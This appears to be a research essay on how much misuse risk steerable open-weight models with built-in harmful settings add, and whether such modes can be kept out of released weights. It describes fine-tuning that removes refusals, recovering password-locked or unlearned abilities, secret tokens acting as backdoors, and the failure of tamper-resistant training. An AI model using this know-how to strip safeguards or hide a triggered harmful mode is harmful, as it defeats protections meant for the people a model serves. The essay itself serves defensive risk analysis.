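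A steerable model could matter more to people who aren't looking for an uncensored one. Someone who installs a well-known company's model to play a game or do homework would have the harmful setting from the start, without ever searching for "uncensored". Dolphin's success suggests that including a model by default can greatly widen its use. We can't tell from any of the surveys how many of these people would try the setting, or how many would then use it against somebody.

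People who want a model that writes abuse may have fewer options than people who want one that simply complies with requests. Uncensored models produce hateful text less readily than malware, and few makers advertise models for hateful text. A model with a strong toxicity setting could therefore produce abuse better than most ready-made variants. But the shortage may also mean that few people want such a model, or that those who do find the existing ones abusive enough.

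## How much harm does the explicit setting add?

The harm a built-in setting adds depends mainly on how many of its users would otherwise have found nothing that worked. Nobody has counted these people, but researchers have worked out how to set up the comparison, and OpenAI has made one for an ordinary open-weight model.

### Six steps for judging a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for judging how much open-weight models add to the risk of misuse. The steps are based on threat modelling, which computer-security teams use to plan for attacks. The last column of this table applies them to a case the paper doesn't discuss, harassment with a toxicity setting.

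| Step | What to establish | Harassment with a toxicity setting |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | One person sends abusive messages to somebody they know |
| Existing risk | How bad the problem is without open models | People already write abuse by hand |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Blocking, moderation by platforms, harassment law |
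| Marginal risk | What open models add to all this | More messages in less time |
| Ease of defence | How defences could adapt | Toxicity filters can catch crude abuse, whoever wrote it |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the answer | Whether the person would have written the messages anyway |

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. They found the analysis incomplete in six, so none of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this doesn't make the studies wrong.

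Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases in full, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk to be low in one case, the automatic discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had managed it with open models.

The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, and people had used one bot on the messaging service Telegram to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But someone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share the result, which others can then use with little skill. Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk to be considerable. Later evidence from Casper and colleagues supports that judgement. They report that altered open image generators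 have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The image case is the closer parallel to a toxicity setting. Skilled people could already make such images, and open models mostly let more people make them.

The judgement about software flaws has held up less well. It assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers. In August 2026, Semafor reported an AISI analysis that put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders who can use the closed models to prepare. A few months is little time to fix the world's software, so a marginal risk that was low in 2024 may be much higher now.

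Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that the six steps are enough to decide on a release. The steps leave out misuse that nobody has thought of yet and the benefits of publishing a model.

### Compared with which world?

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on the baseline it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues mention language models that give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Such a model would add a great deal of risk if nobody could find the information elsewhere, but because it is already on the internet, the model may add none.

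For a steerable model, there are at least three reasonable baselines:

- The same model published without the harmful setting. The difference is what the setting adds.
- No release of this model, with every other model still available. The difference is what the whole release adds, including any new abilities.
- A world without modern AI. The difference is what this release and all the earlier ones have added together.

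Ready-made uncensored variants of a model belong in the comparison only if the developer would have published the model anyway, because people make the variants from the published weights. A developer might defend an "unfiltered" token by pointing out that somebody would upload an uncensored copy the next day. That is a good argument that the token adds little harm to the release, but it doesn't show that the release itself adds little harm.

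The distinction could matter a great deal for a model more capable than any other open model, but it hardly matters for SteerLM Llama-2 13B, because Llama 2 was already public and the abilities of NVIDIA's version were no more dangerous.

Developers don't agree on a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which one they use. A "pre-AI" baseline includes only older technology, such as that of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

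*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) collects the wording of several company policies. Amazon compared its models with existing tools such as internet search, and Microsoft's comparison included the open-weight models available at the time. Meta's highest risk level applied only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". A harmful setting would almost never meet Meta's standard, because anyone able to cause a catastrophe could probably also remove a model's refusals.

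*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much language models add. This seems sensible for crimes with good records, such as fraud. For a toxicity setting, however, it would mix the setting's effect with whatever base models and uncensored variants had already added.

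### Adding up the uplift

Once the baseline is fixed, we can write marginal uplift as a sum over everyone who would try to cause a given harm:

uplift = Σ (chance of success with the release − chance of success with the best alternative) × harm if they succeed

The difference in brackets is zero for a fraudster who already has an uncensored model that works just as well, but for somebody who would otherwise have given up, it equals their whole chance of success with the new setting.

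As an illustration with invented numbers of people, suppose 1,000 people each want one harmful answer. Those who use an uncensored variant, or fine-tune a model themselves, succeed 80% of the time. Those who use the built-in setting succeed 71% of the time. In one scenario, uncensored variants are easy to find. In the other, none exist and only 50 of them know how to fine-tune a model.

| | Variants easy to find | No variants |
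|---|---|---|
| People who use a variant or fine-tune a model, with or without the setting | 850 | 50 |
| People who get an answer only if the setting exists | 100 | 900 |
| People who don't try either | 50 | 50 |
| Successes without the setting | 680 | 40 |
| Successes added by the setting | 71 | 639 |

The two success rates were measured in different tests. The 80% is the average compliance rate of the altered models in Sokhansanj's survey, and the 71% is how often Si and colleagues' unpublished negative mode gave harmful answers to the unsafe questions in one test set. Because the tests used different models, questions and judges, the gap between 71% and 80% doesn't show which route works better.

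The gap does not affect the result. People who would use a variant anyway succeed equally often with and without the release, so they cancel out. The result is therefore the number of people who have only the setting, multiplied by their success rate.

The number of people who have no good alternative matters much more than the setting's success rate. Lowering the rate from 71% to 50% means the setting adds 50 successes where variants are easy to find and 450 where there are none. Raising it to 100% makes those figures 100 and 900. So a setting that always works adds far fewer successes in the first scenario than one that works half the time adds in the second. To estimate uplift, researchers mostly need to know how many people have no good alternative, which benchmarks of harmful answers can't measure.

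Retries make the success rates matter even less. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in two tries would be 92% at a success rate of 71%, and 96% at a rate of 80%. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, but most people would try more than once.

Publishing a convenient setting could even slightly reduce the number of successes. If all 850 users of variants switched to the setting because it was easier, and it really was the weaker tool, they would lose about 77 successes, more than the 71 gained by the newcomers. I wouldn't rely on this, since people who fail with the setting can go back to the variant.

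Thousands of uncensored models are already online, so the situation now looks more like the first scenario. But 100 newcomers is a guess, and the true number could be higher for targeted abuse, which few of these models are advertised for.

Harm, the last part of the formula, varies far more than the chance of success. If 99 of the 100 newcomers would each do one unit of harm and the last would do 1,000, that one person would account for 91% of the added harm. Usually, somebody planning something so serious would also be determined enough to find an uncensored model, so the built-in setting would make almost no difference for them. The setting is more worrying if some people are both dangerous and easily discouraged.

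*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk as absolute numbers rather than percentages, because the same percentage rise means far more extra deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. Similarly, a setting that made phishing slightly more common could do more damage than one that doubled a very rare crime.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

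OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the fullest attempt to measure how much risk an open-weight release adds. The two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before releasing them, OpenAI tested this risk by deliberately making the larger one as dangerous as it could.

Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused unsafe requests. OpenAI points out that this tests the model as published, while a determined attacker would modify it. So it imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could modify gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

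The researchers made altered versions through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward:

- For an anti-refusal version, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with some tuning the model kept its general abilities.
- For a biology version, they added training on biology problems and on searching the web.
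- For a cybersecurity version, they had the model solve 264 hacking puzzles in a working computer environment.

They compared these with three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

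The main biology results for the altered gpt-oss were as follows.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
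| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered models scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. On most tests, some other open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well as the unaltered gpt-oss without web access.

The cybersecurity training helped very little. On professional-level puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the altered model stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because gpt-oss had refused none of the cybersecurity tests. It failed for other reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

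This result matters for harmful settings too, because an "unfiltered" token can only remove refusals. It doesn't help with tasks that the model already attempts and fails.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models but didn't substantially advance them. The finding contributed to its decision to publish.

In this study, the researchers didn't give the competing open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated those models and overstated gpt-oss's relative danger. But their training data was limited and their tools were basic, so a real attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous than they did.

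Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI measured its model against a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The objection is fair, though it is partly about other developers doing less than OpenAI.

A limitation that matters more for steerable models is that OpenAI treated test scores as the only determinant of marginal risk. It acknowledges that models could also differ in how difficult they are to fine-tune or run. A built-in harmful setting mainly changes that difficulty, so comparing only the best achievable scores could miss nearly all of the setting's effect.

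### Running the same test on a steerable model

OpenAI gave its imaginary attacker millions of dollars because it wanted to know the worst that anyone could do. A harmful setting mostly helps people with no budget and little skill. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare what such people achieve with different models:

1. The steerable model, with its harm attributes at their worst values.
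2. A twin trained on the same text without the labels.
3. The best uncensored variant available, and a base model.
4. The steerable model after harmful fine-tuning by experts.

Researchers would assign beginners at random to the first three, with the same deadline and instructions, and count how many obtained something that could really hurt somebody. The difference in that count between beginners using the steerable model and those using its twin would measure what the setting adds. Another group would have to choose their own tools, because giving beginners an uncensored variant doesn't show that they would have found one themselves.

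The version fine-tuned by experts would show the most harm the weights allow. If beginners using the setting could do nearly as much harm, the setting would have given them almost everything expert fine-tuning could. If they fell far short, most of the danger would come from the weights themselves, and deleting the setting would do little to reduce it.

The twin would be affordable for a model like SteerLM, where the developer adds the labels during fine-tuning. For a model that learns its labels in pretraining, the developer would have to pay for pretraining twice, though a smaller pair of models might be enough. The researchers would also have to stop participants from keeping or using the harmful output, which would limit the topics they could safely study.

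Studies in other areas have compared people with and without an AI system, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends such studies for estimating the risk from new abilities. But nobody appears to have published one for a steerable model, or to have repeated OpenAI's comparison on one. Si and colleagues came closest when they measured their three-mode model and the ordinary Qwen3-8B, but they judged the two models' answers differently and included no uncensored variant or human users.

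### The case that steering adds little

Researchers who build steering methods have had to judge the added risk without such evidence. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) concede that anyone can easily use their method to make a model more toxic. But they see "little additional risk", because earlier control methods could already do much the same.

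Their method resembles Pei and colleagues', but it runs the model three times for each new token: on the user's text alone, on the text after a set of kind sentences, and on the text after a set of racist, sexist and vulgar ones. It then adjusts the token's original probability:

new weight = original probability × (P(kind) / (P(kind) + P(toxic)))^ω

Here P(kind) and P(toxic) are the token's probabilities after the two sets of sentences, and ω sets the strength. If an insult has a probability of 10% after the kind sentences and 30% after the toxic ones, setting ω = 2 divides its probability by 4 relative to that of a neutral word that is equally likely after both. Swapping the two sets of sentences multiplies it by 2.25 instead.

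Wingate and colleagues' argument is convincing when applied to expert users. Anybody able to install their code in 2022 could also have used one of the earlier methods, or fine-tuned a model on abusive text. They also tested only versions of GPT-2, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the method worked less well on the larger ones.

The argument is weaker for finished products. Wingate and colleagues also compressed prompts into a few learned vectors, which took one to four hours on a single GPU. They compressed their toxic prompt of about 900 tokens into a single vector, which often worked better than the original. They suggest that people could share compressed prompts in a library. Anyone could then download the toxic one and attach it to the same model without writing any offensive sentences, so publishing the finished vector would help more people misuse the model than publishing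 the method would.

NVIDIA and Salesforce published finished models, so we can't judge how much ordinary users gain from these releases by looking only at what other researchers could already do.

### People who don't look for an alternative

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI examine a closely related argument. Some AI companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has published an equally capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk would then be small. OpenAI said it would do this only if the overall risk of severe harm didn't meaningfully increase, and that it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

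Williams and colleagues say misuse would stay the same only if people know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

A harmful setting could make misuse easier for people who installed a steerable model for some other purpose, since they may not know of an uncensored model or may not want the trouble of setting one up. Combining models might also make misuse more effective. For example, a capable, well-behaved model could collect harmless-looking facts about a person, and a weaker steerable one could turn them into abuse.

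One good reply is that for small-scale harm, the best alternative is often to use no AI. A teenager who wants to insult a classmate can type the insult, and a toxicity setting adds almost nothing unless the teenager wants hundreds of messages or a style they couldn't manage alone.

Another reply is that people without skills can't run the most dangerous models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Some of them work at Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the hardware is expensive. However, people can now rent access to altered models, so the hardware requirement protects us less than it did.

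The low-skill argument therefore applies best to models that are small enough to run on a home computer and good enough to be useful. That group is growing as small models improve.

### Harm to people who never asked for it

The formula counts people who set out to cause harm, but a harmful setting could also affect people using ordinary products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that the original developer can't make them install a correction.

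A harm attribute is one of these inherited features. SteerLM's settings are plain text in the prompt, so a careless company might leave toxicity set to the wrong value, or build a chatbot that lets customers insert new settings. Neither mistake would be possible with a model without this attribute, though people can trick ordinary chatbots in other ways.

The existence of worse models elsewhere doesn't excuse accidental harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice, which hurts more people as more people use models that give it. If a badly configured shopping assistant insults a customer, the relevant comparison is with an assistant that doesn't, because the customer wasn't going to download an uncensored model instead.

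But the labels can also make ordinary use safer. In NVIDIA's test, SteerLM with toxicity set to 0 scored about as well as ChatGPT 3.5. Without any token, Si and colleagues' three-mode model gave better answers than the model it came from. If most users keep a safe default, the labels could prevent more accidental harm than they add in deliberate harm.

### When every step is small

Each release looks less dangerous if the developer compares it with the latest models instead of a fixed point in the past. If every new model is 5% riskier than the last one, no developer has to defend more than a 5% increase, but after 20 releases the risk has grown to 2.65 times its original level.

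Many people have raised this objection. In the first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the problem to a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly coming to the boil. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes judging each open-weight release against the previous ones as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". It argues for being stricter with open weights because a company can still withdraw a closed model if the combined risk turns out to be too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the total risk could rise undetected, and OpenAI gives the same warning in its own study of gpt-oss.

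The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects most strongly to judging a release by its marginal risk. A developer whose next model would add too much risk at once can publish two smaller updates instead and reach the same total risk just as soon. The problem grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post also objects on moral grounds, arguing that a laboratory that handles viruses carelessly can't excuse itself by pointing to another careless laboratory.

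A commenter on the post replied that marginal risks don't simply add up. In the commenter's example, about AI systems that could kill everyone, three reckless developers together create an 89% chance of disaster, but the third adds less than 3 percentage points because the first two have already made disaster so likely. The post's author accepted that the original calculation was too simple.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful models that people can download. Suppose four developers each release one, and a person looking for such a model has an independent 50% chance of success with each developer. The person's chance of finding at least one model is 87.5% with three developers and 93.75% with four. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds only about 6 percentage points to what the other three provide, but if all four withdrew their models, the chance would fall to zero.

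A small marginal risk can thus accurately describe how much harm one developer could prevent alone, but be very misleading about how much all developers cause together. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that their own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all the owners liable.

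Defenders of marginal risk mostly accept the danger but want to keep the method. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) argues for the industry that company safety frameworks are most useful for models that do more than match the effectiveness of existing tools. According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum also recognises that the approach could lead to "risk creep". Williams and colleagues call marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk, and object mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline.

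*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also prefers to measure marginal risk for harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that developers define the baseline clearly. It warns against including models that competitors are expected to release in that baseline, since each company could then use the others' expected recklessness as a reason to be reckless itself. The framework by Kapoor and colleagues allows several baselines, including hypothetical ones, and does not require the latest models to be the baseline. They expected assessments of marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

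Bengio and colleagues suggest combining the measures by checking marginal risk against a fixed limit on the risk society will tolerate. This would stop small increases in risk from adding up indefinitely, but somebody has to set the limit and keep track of the total. It is hard to imagine what the limit would be for abusive text, because nobody measures how much of it comes from language models.

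In the worked example, suppose a second developer publishes an equally good harmful setting after the first has added 639 successes. If the same 900 people can use either model, the second release adds nothing compared with the day before, so the second developer can correctly report an uplift of zero. Removing only the first model would no longer prevent any of the 639 successes, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict both models should still count all of them.

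## Can the harmful mode be kept out of the released weights?

A developer can easily publish a steerable model without a toxicity setting, but it is much harder to publish one that nobody can make abusive, because the weights still contain the language the setting would have brought out. The developer could hide the harmful mode, train it away, or leave the harmful text out of the training data. Leaving the text out works best, but mainly for technical knowledge rather than abuse.

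### Keeping the token secret

Si and colleagues' magic tokens are short random strings that a user would have to know to type in. This can be a good safeguard on a hosted model, where the company's server adds the string to the system prompt out of the user's sight and can reject any user message that contains it. Ten random letters and digits have about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible combinations, and the server can block anyone who tries many of them. If the string leaks, the company can retrain the model with a new one.

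After publication, people can use the model without going through the server. They can try as many strings as they like, and nobody can change a leaked token in copies already on other people's machines. They also don't need the token, because fine-tuning can make the model give the same harmful answers to ordinary requests. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about refusals and input filters. Suppressing knowledge that stays in the weights can plausibly work only when people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

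Researchers have studied hidden abilities with password-locked models, which are trained to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. They then check whether somebody without the password can recover the ability. According to O'Brien and colleagues, past work found that fine-tuning on a few examples brings out hidden abilities very efficiently.

A secret token therefore stops people who would do no more than type it in. This has some value because a built-in setting helps those people most. But if the token leaks once, or one person fine-tunes the model and uploads the result, everyone else can use the harmful mode.

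Secrecy also makes the model harder to check. Outside testers who don't have the token will see only the good behaviour, and a company that builds a product on the model will inherit a mode it doesn't know about. Whatever the developer intended, a secret harmful mode is a backdoor (harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger switches on). Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass between many parties, which makes it easier for one of them to introduce a backdoor.

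### Training the mode away

Before release, the developer could delete the token, or fine-tune the model to answer safely when the token appears. Deleting the token removes the switch but leaves everything the model learned from the harmful examples. Fine-tuning might remove that learning or only hide it.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a test that can tell the two apart, using knowledge of biology related to weapons. They started with a model that had learned some of this material and applied Circuit Breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations whenever the subject comes up. Then they fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, and the safeguard quickly stopped working. The same articles didn't improve the scores of other models in the study that had never learned the material. The articles therefore can't have taught the first model the biology, so the knowledge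 must still have been in its weights.

A harmful mode is probably at least as hard to delete. Even if Si and colleagues had erased everything their token added, the model could still have written harmful answers, as the ordinary Qwen3-8B did for their training data.

A better option is to publish a version that never had the mode. NVIDIA could have made one by repeating SteerLM's fine-tuning without the toxicity label. That model would have no harmful setting to recover, though people could still fine-tune it like any other open-weight model.

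### Training against tampering

Tamper-resistant training aims to hide a behaviour so well that attackers can't easily bring it back. One common approach is to rehearse the attack many times during training:

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful material, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how good the altered copy is at the harmful task.
3. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while keeping the model good at everything else.

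In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

loss on ordinary text(θ) + λ × harmful ability(attack(θ))

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, and λ sets how much ordinary quality the developer will give up for resistance.

Casper and colleagues point out that each of these methods trains against only a narrow class of attacks, while a real attacker can choose other data, settings or techniques. Models that do resist attack tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to test one well-known method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's writing.

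Published estimates of how much tampering these safeguards survive seem to conflict. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues say fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Casper and colleagues say the best methods last for several hundred steps when someone other than their inventors tests them. The inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

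Part of the disagreement comes from the units. An example is one piece of training text, while a step is one update of the weights. Each step usually uses a small batch of examples, and an attacker can go through the same examples many times:

steps = examples × passes ÷ batch size

An attack that makes 15 passes over 80 examples, with a batch size of 4, takes 300 steps, so an attack can use fewer than 100 examples and still take several hundred steps.

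The original studies differ widely on both measures. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for their statement. O'Brien and colleagues list attack sizes for four of these, by Hu and colleagues, Che and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger. The table gives the largest numbers each study used. The last column is valid only if the other three figures in the row come from the same attack.

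| Study | Examples | Batch size | Steps | Passes through the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | About 2 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 10 |

Only Hu and colleagues used fewer than 100 examples throughout. That doesn't contradict Bengio and colleagues, because the table shows the most examples each team used, and some of the attacks may have succeeded with far fewer.

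The two statements also differ in that Bengio and colleagues describe how little it can take to undo unlearning, whereas Casper and colleagues report the most steps any method has survived in independent tests, which is several hundred. Casper and colleagues add that leading methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps.

Even several hundred steps of fine-tuning would hardly slow down an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anybody who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

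### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the data before training so that models would not learn it. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, one with all the data and the others with filtered versions.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had picked out of scientific papers related to biological threats. Documents with at least two of the terms went on to the second stage, a small classifier that judged whether they dealt with the subject. About 92% of web documents never reached the classifier, which saved computation. The version of the filter that used the most computation needed 0.83% as much as training the model.

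The "strong" filter didn't use the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught, or 8.4% of the web pages. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier with a threshold of 50%, they discarded only 0.94% of the pages. By that standard, nearly nine in ten of the pages the strong filter discarded were harmless. The "weak" filter treated most of the data the same way, but used the classifier, with a much stricter threshold, in the last 50 billion tokens of training.

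To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model can get 46% of the questions right without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the choices.

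| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on the two biology tests. General ability is the average of four ordinary tests, and filtering barely changed it.

When the model rated the answers separately, filtering reduced its score to about the level of guessing. In the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because they had learned some general tricks for such tests. The unfiltered model wasn't an expert, so the experiment shows only that filtering can keep a fairly weak model from learning a modest amount of biology. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its knowledge.

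O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 24,453 relevant scientific papers, going through the collection twice. Even after 10,000 steps, these models had improved only somewhat and still performed well below the unfiltered one.

The attack was still small in absolute terms. Training each model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so at the same speed, the attack's 305 million tokens would take about nine GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost less than $30, while the contract for all the team's pretraining runs was worth $476,000.

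Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training material for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. They chose not to publish the documents they had filtered out. When they fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the filtered documents that the classifier had rated most dangerous, the models learned less than they did from the scientific papers.

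They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than one with none. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests.

### When the attacker supplies the missing facts

Filtered models can still use facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model kept it from using the relevant abstract to answer. But all the defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

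In a later post on the forum LessWrong, the paper's lead author, O'Brien (2026), worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. In 2025, O'Brien had argued that a person with a search tool would gain little from also having a model, since they could read the search results themselves. AI agents have weakened that argument. O'Brien knows how to code but still gets enormous help from agents that run experiments around the clock. Agents might similarly help someone who has the right scientific papers but lacks the time or skill to work through them.

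Filtering has also moved from small experiments to very large models. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters, while trying to preserve its general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions.

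The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still succeeded most of the time and did better than its predecessor. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak". The results also apply only to the model as Moonshot trained it, and an attacker could fine-tune it on the missing material.

Hacking may be unusually hard to filter out, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected abilities. They also conclude that filtering out a niche topic, unlike filtering out a whole field, doesn't build durable safeguards. The filter's details also seem to matter, since one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss didn't work.

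### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering withholds the knowledge from everyone, including people with a good reason to use it. A developer might instead want to give approved vaccine researchers a complete model and the public a safer one, without paying for pretraining twice.

Gradient routing is a technique meant to keep the harmful mode out of the released weights. The developer reserves some of the model's weights for a subject, such as virology. Training on text labeled as virology changes only those weights. The developer then deletes them from the copy to be released and keeps the complete model on a private server.

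Gradient routing could also reduce the harm from labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved weights may already be so specialised that they absorb much of what the model learns from such a document, even if it is unlabelled. Some of the knowledge may spread to the other weights, though. A developer could check for this with O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia test, by fine-tuning the public version on unrelated text and seeing whether the virology knowledge returns. As with filtering, a user could still put the missing facts in the prompt or try to train them back in.

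The method seems less promising for preventing abusive writing. A developer could reserve some weights for abusive writing and delete them, but the remaining weights would still have to encode the same words and the concept of an insult. A few examples would probably be enough to get the model to write insults again.

A company could also publish most of the model and run the remaining layers only on its own server. Users would then need the server for every answer, so the company could refuse harmful requests. But the two parts have to exchange data for each token, which makes the model slower, and users can't run it on their own as they can with ordinary open weights. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model. Researchers don't yet know how much harder this is with large models.

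### Why filtering does so little against abuse

O'Brien and colleagues wondered why filtering had worked so well for biology when earlier filtering of toxic and harmful text had sometimes made models easier to attack. They took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary web data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and tried to make them comply with harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 requests, giving higher scores for more successful compliance.

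| Attack | Ordinary data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The filtered model behaved perfectly when it was not under attack. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on 3,900 examples, it was no safer than the ordinary model and considerably more vulnerable to harmful examples in the prompt. Circuit Breaking helped a little, lowering the filtered model's score after fine-tuning to 0.38.

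These models are small, and the comparison may not isolate the effect of filtering. The filtered model's file name suggests that its training also included rewritten passages, refusals and markers for unsafe content. Even so, the combination made strikingly little difference after fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect the explanation is how precise the knowledge has to be. Instructions for handling a dangerous virus depend on exact facts that appear in relatively few documents, so a model that never sees those documents won't learn them. Insults use words that remain in the training data after any filtering, and a model needs only a few examples to learn the tone. A model can likewise learn to try to comply with harmful requests from a few examples, although it also needs knowledge to comply well.

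This is a particular problem for steerable models, because the three harm attributes in SteerLM (toxicity, violence and inappropriate content) are the kind of behaviour that filtering removes least durably. Filtering out abusive text can make a model more polite by default, but developers can't expect it to stay polite after someone fine-tunes it. Filtering works best for subjects like dangerous biology, which developers have little reason to offer as a setting.

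### Keeping toxic text on purpose

There is some evidence that training a model on more toxic text makes its toxicity easier to reduce later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on different mixtures of clean and toxic data. As the share of toxic text rose, the model's internal representation of toxicity became easier to separate from other concepts. The models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but activation steering then reduced their toxicity with less damage to their general ability.

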